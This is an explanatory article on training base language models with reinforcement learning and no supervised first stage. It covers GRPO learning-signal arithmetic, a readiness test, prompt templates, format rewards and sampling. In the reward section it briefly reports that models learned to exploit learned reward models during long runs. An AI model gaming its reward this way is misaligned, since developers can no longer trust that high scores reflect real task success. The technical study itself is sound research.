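# Cold-start alignment: training a base model on rewards or preferences without a supervised first stage

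## What a cold start is and what the usual warm start supplies

A large language model begins as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually turn it into an assistant, or into a model that can reason through a mathematics problem, with two further stages of training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In the second, it learns from judgements of responses, such as which of two answers people prefer or whether an answer is correct.

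A cold start skips supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and trains the base model directly on rewards or preferences, whereas the usual warm start begins with SFT on suitable examples. Developers may want to avoid using these examples because they cost money to collect and may tie a model to the habits of whoever wrote them. But SFT serves several purposes, and a developer who skips it has to achieve each one another way or find out that it was unnecessary.

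### One prompt through the usual sequence

Lambert's lecture on post-training, *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, gives a typical request: "Explain opportunity cost in economics." For a base model, that sentence is only the opening of some text, which could plausibly continue with an explanation or with the next question on an exam paper. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) gives real cases from base models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In one, the prompt was a request for a creative solution to the troubles of Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. Instead of answering, Llama-3.1-8B continued with a question about how Clara could work out what to do, and Gemma-3-12B added a note on how the solution would be graded. Either line could well follow such a paragraph in a workbook.

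SFT addresses this directly. Someone writes a good explanation of opportunity cost, and the model trains on it much as it did in pretraining, by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, the negative log-probability of the example response $y^*$ given the prompt $x$. After training on thousands of such pairs, the model is most likely to follow a question with an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that made the sequence famous. For the supervised stage, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations from hired labellers.

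The next step replaces writing with judging. The fine-tuned model produces several explanations of opportunity cost and a labeller ranks them, four to nine at a time in InstructGPT. A reward model (a copy of an SFT model whose output layer gives way to one that emits a single number) then learns to predict the ranking. Its loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $y_w$ the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. A lead of one point stands for a predicted 73% chance that a person would prefer that response.

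The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes a new explanation, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step, with 31,000 prompts and no example responses or new human labels.

Some prompts allow a simpler judge. Lambert's example is the sum of all primes below 20: a program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 or 0. For code, the program runs tests. Such a checkable reward takes the place of the reward model and leaves the rest of the loop as it was. (Direct preference optimisation, DPO, drops the separate reward model in a different way, by training on the preference pairs themselves.)

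### How the first stage became standard

Ouyang and colleagues took their three steps from earlier work on summarisation and text continuation and applied them to the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Output quality was lowest for plain GPT-3, higher for GPT-3 with the examples, higher again for the SFT model, and highest after reinforcement learning.

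None of the baselines, though, went straight from GPT-3 to reinforcement learning, so the experiment showed that the later stages improve on SFT but not whether they depend on it.

Even so, developers built this order into their training tools. In *NeMo-Aligner*, which describes an NVIDIA toolkit, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) call SFT "an important prerequisite step" because, they argue, a base model is very unlikely to produce responses that follow instructions. But how often good responses appear depends on the model and the task. The best-known counterexample is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a base model on checkable rewards with no SFT in between (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

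### The objective

Most of these methods pursue the same goal, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write as

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim p_Q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[R(q,o)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid q)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a prompt from the training collection $p_Q$, and $o$ is a response. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. $R(q,o)$ is the reward, from a rule or a reward model, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of some earlier model, normally the one that training started from. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference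 model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is about 0.2 points of reward for a response that has become eight times as probable as it was under the reference model.

A base model is a tolerable reference model when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is small, but it severely limits what training can achieve when $\beta$ is large. For $\beta>0$, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)\,e^{R(q,o)/\beta}$. Suppose good responses earn 1, all others earn 0, and the odds of a good response from the base model are 1 to 1,000. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies those odds by about 22,000, so good responses make up about 96% of the output. With $\beta=0.5$, the factor is about 7, and even perfect optimisation leaves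 good responses under 1% of the output.

Liu and colleagues explain that, with a learned reward model, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A rule that checks answers does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from such text, so many developers set $\beta=0$ and save the memory that the reference model would occupy. Lambert describes this as the usual choice for single-turn mathematics, but reports that developers are starting to use the penalty again for long tasks with tools, where it helps stability.

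### The jobs of a warm start

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does at least five things. It teaches the model a response format, where to stop, and how to follow instructions, and it gives the next training stage a usable reference model and a higher rate of rewarded samples.

Format matters because a program usually has to read the output. In *Temp-R1* (2026), an agent that answers questions about dated facts, every response must put its plans, searches and final answer in tags, and the untrained base model struggled to produce valid ones. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, similarly argue that in classifying hateful memes, reinforcement learning has trouble learning the output structure and the task at the same time. Format matters even more in tool use, since one malformed call can spoil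 a whole episode. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) reports scores for a small vision model that calls tools and corrects itself. On CVBench, a test of visual understanding, reinforcement learning alone reached 75.3, SFT alone 77.9, and both together 83.8. On CountBench, a counting test, the scores were much closer, at 72.0, 72.4 and 74.9 in the same order. Format can't account for the whole difference, because the SFT examples also demonstrated how to check and revise an answer.

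As Barolo explains in *From Tokens to Agents* (2026), an end marker follows every text in pre-training, so a base model learns to stop where documents end. Runaway text was fairly rare when Cheng and colleagues let three base models run to a limit of 4,000 tokens. Between 0.05% and 4.3% of responses hit the limit, depending on model and task; for the instruction-tuned versions, the highest rate was 0.12%. The base models also sometimes stopped too early. Coding prompts that closed with the marks that end a code block often got an empty reply, presumably because the text looked finished. Deleting the marks fixed this without any training. When five worked examples came before the question, the base models often answered it and then invented further questions and answers. A checker that reads the last number in a response would then mark a correct answer wrong.

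Instruction following overlaps with both of these but goes further, since a tidy response that ends in the right place can still ignore the request. *BLEUBERI* (2025) suggests that imitation is not the only way to teach it. Base models often failed to follow instructions, but did so after reinforcement learning with a reward that counts word overlap with a reference answer. This method still relied on examples, but used them to compute the reward instead of an imitation loss.

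In the standard pipeline, as Shen and colleagues describe it, the SFT model is the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. It is also the fixed reference for the penalty, a role that outsiders tend to overlook. In InstructGPT, it also generated most of the responses that labellers compared, and the labellers' demonstrations set the zero point of the reward scale. Without SFT, all of these need a replacement. Training with a checkable reward and no penalty makes most of those replacements unnecessary, which is one reason cold starts caught on first in mathematics and code.

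The remaining job is to make success frequent enough to learn from. If a model never samples a correct response, Liu and colleagues point out, there is no reward signal and reinforcement learning cannot improve it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, shows the problem in its arithmetic. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and gives response $i$ the advantage

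$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

so that responses above the group's average become more likely and those below it less. If every response in the group fails, every numerator is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. With 16 samples per prompt, a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries gets at least one success in only 1.6% of groups. At one success in five, 97% of groups contain one. Even a mediocre set of examples can carry a model across that gap.

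### Two meanings of "cold start"

The literature uses "cold start" both for training without SFT and for the SFT stage that prevents this. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek collects "thousands of cold-start data" as SFT examples for the model that followed R1-Zero. The usage spread quickly. In *Temp-R1*, the "cold start" is the SFT phase, and in *ZipRL* (2026), the "Cold Start phase" is SFT on 1,155 GPT-4o transcripts that passed two filters. Kmainasi and colleagues instead use "cold-start" for runs with no SFT beforehand. Lambert uses both senses on a single slide, with "No SFT warm-start" for R1-Zero and "Cold-start SFT" for R1.

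From here on, "cold start" means training from a base model without SFT, and "seed data" means the examples used for a warm start. Some papers call a cold start "R1-Zero-like training", and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) calls it "zero RL training". If a paper uses "cold start" for a stage with a dataset of responses to imitate, that is a warm start in the terms used here.

### Three starting points

A second confusion does more damage, because it concerns what the experiments measured. Papers that skip SFT begin from quite different models.

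Some cold-start runs begin from a true base model. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a prompt template, and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or only continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind R1-Zero, answered least often, and they call it "a nearly pure base model".

The Qwen2.5 models in the same test answered every time. Their developer, Alibaba, had included question-and-answer pairs in the pre-training data for the mathematics versions, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this made the models "SFT-like" before any SFT. The second starting point is a base model with help. The help may come from mid-training, a late stage of text prediction on selected data such as mathematics or instructions, or from a prompt template, fixed text that presents the question as part of a conversation between a user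 and an assistant. The right template raised the answering rate of the Llama and DeepSeek models, but the wrong one can greatly reduce accuracy. With the same weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own and 0.0% with DeepSeek's, so a base model's accuracy means little unless the template is known.

The third starting point is a model that has already had instruction or reasoning training, but no SFT on the new task. Kmainasi and colleagues start their cold runs from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. *ASTER* (2026), a study of reasoning with tools, calls Qwen3-4B-2507-Thinking its "base model" and labels direct reinforcement learning on it "Zero". *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) uses "base model" for Qwen2.5-VL, which Alibaba released in instruction-tuned form. In that study, direct reinforcement learning scored 66.1, 71.2 and 56.4 on three video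 benchmarks, against 61.7, 64.3 and 53.5 when a round of SFT came first. This is decent evidence that poor examples can damage a capable model, but very weak evidence that a true base model can do without examples, since most of the five jobs were complete before the experiment began.

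## Testing whether the base model can learn from reward

Making success frequent enough to learn from is the function of a warm start that is easiest to measure in advance. A developer can sample responses from the base model, score them with the checker that training will use, and calculate how much of each batch would provide any learning signal.

### How many prompts teach anything

Reward training learns from rewards and nothing else. In REINFORCE, the plainest policy-gradient method, each response pushes the weights towards making that response more likely, and the size of the push is its reward. If every response in the batch earns 0, the pushes add up to nothing. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt with one another, so it also learns nothing from a prompt that the model always solves. (A penalty for leaving the reference model would still move the weights, but only back towards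 the reference.)

Let $p$ be the chance that one response to a given prompt succeeds, and suppose GRPO draws $G$ responses independently. All of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$. In every other case the group contains both successes and failures, so the chance of a useful group is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

For groups of 16 and batches of 32 prompts, this gives:

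| Success rate $p$ | Groups with mixed results | Useful prompts per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 26 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 32 |
| 90% | 81% | 26 |

In the top row, 60% of batches contain no successes, so most of the time the developer generates 512 responses and the weights don't change.

The table also shows how much a warm start helps. Examples that raise $p$ from 0.1% to 1% multiply the number of useful prompts by about nine, and going from 1% to 10% multiplies it by five and a half. Going from 10% to 50% adds only six useful prompts per batch. So a model that already succeeds one time in ten would gain few useful prompts from examples, though it may still need them to learn the format or where to stop.

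Larger groups don't yield more useful prompts unless the developer also samples more responses. At $p=1\%$, splitting the same 512 responses into 8 groups of 64 gives 3.8 useful prompts instead of 4.8. When success is rare, the number of useful prompts is roughly the number of responses times $p$, however they are grouped.

GRPO gives a rare success a lot of weight. If one response in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, and each failure's is about −0.26. A lucky guess that earns the reward gets the same advantage.

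The formula applies to each prompt separately, so putting a model's average accuracy into it can give a wrong result. A model that always solves one prompt in ten and never solves the others has an average accuracy of 10%, but none of its groups is useful. A test therefore has to measure how success is spread over the prompts.

### What theory says about rare success

If a success takes $1/p$ tries on average, a model should need roughly $1/p$ responses to learn each lesson. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a version of this for a simplified language model in which training changes only the last linear layer. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is $N$ tokens long and uses a vocabulary of $k$ tokens. They also assume that some setting of the weights scores each correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least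 $\gamma$, given that the earlier tokens are right. The reward is 1 for the exact response and 0 for anything else.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the base model gives to the correct response. Where $\alpha$ is not vanishingly small, a variant of policy gradient can raise that probability to $1-\varepsilon$ with a number of reward queries (responses sent to the checker) of order

$$\frac{1/\alpha+1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

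apart from logarithmic factors. The $1/\alpha$ is the wait for a success. While that term dominates, a base model at 1% needs ten times as many queries as one at 10%.

Outside what they call the base model's support, where the model does hardly better than picking tokens at random, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Picking each of $N$ tokens at random from $k$ options gives the correct response with probability $k^{-N}$, which is about $10^{-193}$ for one of their synthetic tasks ($N=128$, $k=32$). For a whole collection of prompts, the number of queries needed to get the error below 5% depends on $\alpha$ for the prompt at the fifth percentile. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so in the worst case no algorithm that receives only rewards for finished responses can do much better.

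Rewards for each step do avoid this problem. If a checker can confirm after every token that the response is right so far, the model can retry that token until it passes. The worst case then falls from order $k^N$ to order $Nk$, which is 4,096 in the example. In the synthetic experiment, 4 of the 32 clusters of prompts started with a success probability below $10^{-12}$. Final rewards improved none of them over 4,000 training steps, whereas step rewards raised their average success probability. But the theory assumes accurate step rewards, which someone would have to build for most real tasks.

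These proofs are more a warning about the worst case than a forecast, because a real mathematics problem has many correct solutions and a base model is far from random. There is less evidence from full-sized models. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu drew 64 responses per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from Qwen3-8B-Base and from its post-trained version. The post-trained model did better over most of the range, but both models failed all 64 attempts on some problems. That fits the theory, although 64 samples can't distinguish a problem the model can never solve from one it solves once in a thousand tries.

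Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the responses someone has to judge separately from those the model has to generate, which the $1/\alpha$ rule does not. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between the probability that the ideal policy gives a response and the probability that the starting model gives it. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative responses can keep the number of judgements modest even when coverage is poor. But the number of responses that any algorithm in their framework has to generate is at least on the order of that ratio or $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, whichever is smaller. ($R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $\beta$ the penalty coefficient. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ is about 22,000, as in the earlier example.) Their analysis also assumes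 a model that is linear on top of frozen features. For a cold start on human judgements, clever exploration might therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but a base model that almost never writes a good response will still have to generate a large number of responses.

### Good coverage can get worse

A base model can pass any test of coverage before training and lose that coverage during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case with a single prompt in which the base model draws the best response at least once in six tries, yet REINFORCE needs exponentially many steps to get close to the maximum reward. At first, the average reward climbs steadily while the probability of the best response collapses. Progress then stalls because that response has become so unlikely. The proof uses exact gradients, so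 unlucky sampling did not cause the slowdown.

For example, suppose the best response has probability 17% and reward 1, a runner-up has probability 60% and reward 0.9, and the remaining 23% is spread over a great many responses with reward 0. The average reward is 0.71. When each response has its own adjustable score, REINFORCE changes that score in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.049 for the best response and 0.114 for the runner-up. Because the runner-up's score rises more, the best response becomes less likely even though the average reward goes up.

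A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent this. The penalty must be weak for the policy to get near the maximum reward, and a weak penalty has a strong effect only after the probability of a correct response has already fallen. However, the example depends on partial credit. With a single prompt and pass-or-fail rewards, the average reward is the probability of a correct response, so one can't rise while the other falls. The risk is therefore most direct for reward models and graded scores. With checkable answers, the analogous worry is that training on many prompts at once raises the average reward while correct responses to some prompts become too rare to learn from.

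Huang and colleagues analyse a remedy that periodically resets the reference model to the latest policy and keeps the penalty strong between resets. If training solves each round exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{tR/\beta}$. Five rounds at $\beta=0.5$ multiply the odds of a good response by about 22,000, as much as one round at $\beta=0.1$, but no single round has to change the policy much. The shortfall from the maximum reward is at most $\beta\log C/t$, where $C$ is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce a best response.

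Real training solves each round only approximately. They prove that if the errors are small enough, the shortfall still shrinks at nearly this rate, and that on most prompts (at least 79% for 100 rounds) every policy during training draws a best response at least half as often as the base model did. For stylised versions of PPO and GRPO with resets, the number of samples and training steps then grows only polynomially as $C$ rises or the permitted shortfall shrinks. In the constructed case, where $C$ is at most 6, the number of steps REINFORCE needs grows exponentially as the permitted shortfall shrinks.

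The full guarantees for samples and steps again cover only linear models on frozen features. They also treat each response as a single choice, so they don't cover long tasks with tools. Resets preserve existing coverage but don't create more. Because $C$ averages the number of tries each prompt needs, one prompt in a thousand that needs a million tries adds 1,000 to it, and a prompt with no chance of success makes it infinite.

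### What a base model may already contain

Published cold-start results are a poor guide to a new model unless one knows what the base models were trained on. Qwen2.5-Math's pre-training data included question-and-answer pairs, and assistant-like text can come from at least two other sources. The first is the web, which now contains a great deal of chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama were trained on other models' outputs, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean. The second is mid-training, where developers add such text on purpose.

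Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied how the opening tokens of a response affect reasoning in Olmo-3-7B, whose training data are public. In its mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces open with the word "Okay". The base model scored 42% on MATH-500. When the researchers fixed the first two tokens of its response (a full stop with a blank line, then "Okay"), it scored 78%. The released version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, opening with "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%.

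They then tested whether the association was the cause by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mid-training text and retraining the model. Opening with "Chicken" then took the model from 2.4% to 37.2%, about as high as "Okay" reached on the same data. In their own reinforcement learning run on Olmo, training raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65, while the base and trained models largely agreed on how to continue once the first tokens were in place.

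So in these runs, the cold start helped in good part by making the model begin its answers in a way that its mid-training data had already tied to careful reasoning. That is useful, but we can infer little from it about a base model with no such traces in its data. It also means that a test with the wrong opening can badly underestimate a model.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes an extreme case, a corpus that includes instruction following, answer formats and reasoning traces from the start. Two 600-million-parameter models of the same design, trained on ordinary text from Wikipedia and from educational PDFs, could not produce valid multiple-choice answers without further training. All three are base models in the sense that they have only been trained to predict text, but a cold start would be very different for the model trained on the first corpus than for the other two.

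### What predicts the gains

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that reachable solutions matter. Its task uses two operations on a five-digit string. One rotates the string by one place, and the other adds three to its first digit (modulo ten). Each problem chains two to four operations, and a response earns a reward only if every step is right. Qu first taught three small models the two operations separately, until they were nearly perfect at each. Qu also trained some copies on 100 or 300 examples of chained operations. All the copies then received 150 GRPO updates. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved in one try, before and after GRPO.

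| Model | No chained examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 75.1 → 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 47.6 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 96.0 → 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0 → 0 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

For two of the three models, knowing the component skills was not enough for reward training to work. A hundred examples raised their success rate to around 5%, and reward training improved it from there. Gemma could apparently start learning from reward because, as Qu found on checking the training prompts, it had already solved 6 of 2,000 at least once. It had solved none of the 150 held-out problems in 64 tries each, so a forecast based on those problems would have wrongly predicted that reward training would fail.

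None of these runs is a cold start, because every checkpoint had task-specific SFT, and the task is a toy. Qu also concedes that the measure of separate skills has not been shown to predict anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions predicts. It may still help in deciding whether to teach a model a missing skill or give it examples of combining the skills it already has.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, by Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), appears to conflict with this result. They found that Qwen2.5-1.5B learned from reward to combine facts stored in its weights with facts in the prompt, provided that SFT had taught it each skill separately. But after SFT on the separate skills alone, the model already answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions. By the formula above, an average prompt at that success rate gives a useful group nearly every time. The two studies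 are consistent if learning from reward depends on whether the model already produces some complete solutions.

The difficulty of the prompts relative to the model's ability matters for the same reason. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. On problems within that range, reinforcement learning made the first try more reliable but did not raise pass@128, the chance of at least one success in 128 tries. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, did raise pass@128 on harder problems. They recommend keeping prompts that the model fails on one try but solves within several.

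Base models with similar initial success rates can still differ in how much they learn from reward. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical PPO training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. They found that before training, Qwen's responses much more often included checking a result or abandoning a failing approach.

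To test whether the habits were the cause, the researchers gave Llama a short warm start on examples that displayed them, and it then matched Qwen. Examples with the same habits but *wrong* answers worked just as well. Filler text of the same length did not help, leaving Llama at about 30–35%. This is good evidence that the habits were a cause, though only for one game and two small models. It also suggests checking whether the successful responses contain any method that training could usefully reinforce, which a count of successes would miss.

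*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that, across checkpoints of a single model, higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally goes with higher pass@k after it. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) combines 20 benchmark scores with pass@16 sampling to predict how well a checkpoint will use tools after post-training. Calibrating this predictor required post-training a series of earlier checkpoints, so it suits a laboratory that is pre-training its own model more than one that has downloaded someone else's.

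Predictions for individual prompts are much weaker. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen training runs on two starting models, one of which had already learned from reasoning examples. Largely the same rarely solved problems improved across runs, but the starting model's success rate on those problems correlated only weakly with the gains (0.19 and 0.29). The gains from one existing run predicted those of a new run better (0.52 and 0.34). A developer can therefore use sampling to check whether there will be anything to learn from, but a trial run is a better guide to what the model will learn.

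### A readiness test

The test should draw on the same prompts as training. A random sample of 500 is a reasonable size, with the hardest and most important kinds marked so they can be examined separately. The test should also use the planned run's temperature, length limit and checker, because each affects the success rate.

A short test of templates is useful before the main measurement, because the wrong template can ruin a capable model's score, as Liu and colleagues found. The test can compare no template, a plain question-and-answer layout and the model's own chat format. The next step is to test a few opening words for the response. Wang and colleagues choose these with little compute and without knowing any answers. They take 20 openings to which the model assigns high probability, use each to sample 16 responses to each of 30 problems, and keep the opening whose final answers agree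 with one another most. On Olmo, this came within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings.

With the template settled, draw 64 responses per prompt. That makes 32,000 responses, about as many as 62 training batches of the size used above. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against estimating pass@k by drawing exactly $k$ samples and looking for a success, which gives noisy results. It is better to draw more samples once and calculate from the count. The same approach gives the chance of a useful group directly. If $c$ of $n$ responses to a prompt succeed, an unbiased estimate for groups of $G$ is

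$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{G}+\binom{c}{G}}{\binom{n}{G}}$$

For example, a prompt with two successes in 64 samples has a 44% chance of being useful when groups contain 16 samples. The average of this chance over all the prompts, multiplied by 32, is the expected number of useful prompts in the first batch.

Some prompts will show no success. Their success rates are best treated as unknown for now, because a prompt with a true success rate of 1% will fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. Drawing another 256 samples for a selection of these prompts, for 320 in all, lowers the chance of seeing no success to about 4%.

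The next step is to read some responses, starting with the failures. If many contain the right answer in a form that the checker can't read, or run out of room before giving one, the obstacle is format, and a better template or a more tolerant checker may fix it without any seed data. Duan found that missing final answers accounted for part of the later gains on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The successes need reading too, because some may be guesses. On four-option questions, pure guessing succeeds 25% of the time and makes 99% of groups "useful", so a model that can't do the task would still get a top score on the test. On longer problems, it helps to look for the checking and backtracking that separated Qwen from Llama.

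The count of mixed groups is of little use with a learned reward model, because two responses almost never get exactly the same score. Even a group of sixteen bad answers will have a highest-scoring one. A person should instead judge how often sixteen samples include at least one response a user would accept.

No study gives a universal threshold, and Qu says the choice is still open, but the arithmetic suggests a rough one. If at least half the prompts give useful groups, rare success is not a reason for a warm start. If the figure is nearer 15%, a cold start wastes most of its early sampling, and the developer should first check what remains after dropping prompts that the model always or never solves. A few thousand varied prompts would be enough, but a few hundred easy ones that don't resemble the target task probably would not.

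In doubtful cases, it helps to train for 50 to 100 steps and sample again. Qwen began improving on Countdown at around step 30, although a test of starting accuracy would have rated it no higher than Llama. If prompts that had no successes before the trial now have some, the cold start is working, even if the model did poorly on the first test.

The case against a cold start is strong when the model's success rate on the important prompts stays near zero under every template, even with lenient grading, and a trial run doesn't raise it. It is also strong when the successes turn out to be guesses. A larger run would mostly produce more failures, while in Qu's experiment a hundred supervised examples were enough to raise two models' success rates above zero.

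## Running reinforcement learning from a base model with checkable answers

Once a base model has passed the readiness test, training repeats one loop. The developer puts questions into a template, samples several responses to each, scores them with a rule, turns the scores into advantages and updates the weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is still the standard example. DeepSeek ran this loop for 10,400 updates on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

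DeepSeek skipped SFT partly to save labour and partly because the team suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. One reason given in *DeepSeek-R1* is that written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking behind them. R1-Zero's success shows that this model didn't need such solutions, but we would need a comparison with a warm-started run to show that they would have held it back.

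### The template

For a cold start, the developer has to find a template that a text predictor will continue with an answer, whereas after a warm start the right template is the one in the SFT examples. R1-Zero's template described a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a user's question and then answers it, with the reasoning inside "think" tags and the answer inside "answer" tags. After this description came the question and then the label that opens the assistant's turn. DeepSeek left out advice on how to reason so that it could observe what training produced by itself.

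*SimpleRL-Zoo* trained ten base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and needed two prompt templates. The stronger models got a chat template that asked for a boxed final answer. In early trials, weaker models responded to such a template with a lot of irrelevant text and training became unstable, so they got a plain question-and-answer template with a line asking for step-by-step reasoning.

A poor template also makes the gains from training look larger than they are. Before Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it averaged 33.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with no template, 24.2% with Qwen's own and 7.9% with DeepSeek's. They trained a version under each condition, and with suitable questions all three reached about 40%. That is a gain of about 7 points measured from the no-template score and about 32 measured from the DeepSeek score. Most of the larger gain comes from undoing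 the template's harm, so the fair baseline is the base model's score with its best template.

The template also affected which questions worked. With DeepSeek's template, the model plateaued lower when trained on a narrow set of 2,000 basic arithmetic problems than on broader sets. With Qwen's template, the best result came from training on 8,000 grade-school problems, which were far easier than the tests. Liu and colleagues infer that when the template suits the model, training mostly reinforces sound reasoning the model can already do, so it doesn't need to learn anything new from the questions.

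### The reward

R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. The training questions covered mathematics, code, science and logic, but DeepSeek excluded proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

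A base model has to discover the required format by sampling, whereas a warm-started model already uses it. Rewarding the format gives the base model something to learn from while correct answers are rare. If all sixteen answers in a group are wrong, the model learns nothing from an accuracy reward alone. With a format reward added, their total rewards differ when only some of them use the required tags, so the weights change, but the model learns only to use the tags.

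The model may also have to learn from the reward where to stop, which it would otherwise learn from SFT examples. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes cold starts on base models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters, and tests two format rules on the smaller one. When the rule required only "think" tags, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat, because the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. The other rule prevented this by requiring closed "answer" tags followed directly by the end-of-text marker.

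As their questions became harder, Tang and colleagues found that correct answers could take too many forms for a matching rule to recognize. They switched to a language model that compared each response with the reference answer. This makes more questions usable, but it brings back some of the risk of reward hacking that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

### Sampling and choice of questions

For each update, DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 responses each, sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. To save time, the system generated 8,192 responses at once and split them into 16 batches, one for each update. The whole run took 650 rounds of sampling, or about 5.3 million responses.

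A model trained from a cold start has no examples to imitate and can learn only from the responses it generates, so variety in those responses matters. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports better average results from training at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 than at 0.6 or 0.8. On Mistral-Small-24B, accuracy after 100 steps was about 6 points higher with groups of 32 responses than with groups of 8, though the larger groups required four times as much sampling. Training was unstable with groups of 4. Tang and colleagues also found that the model learned fastest per step with groups of 32 but fastest per hour with groups of 8, and they settled on 16.

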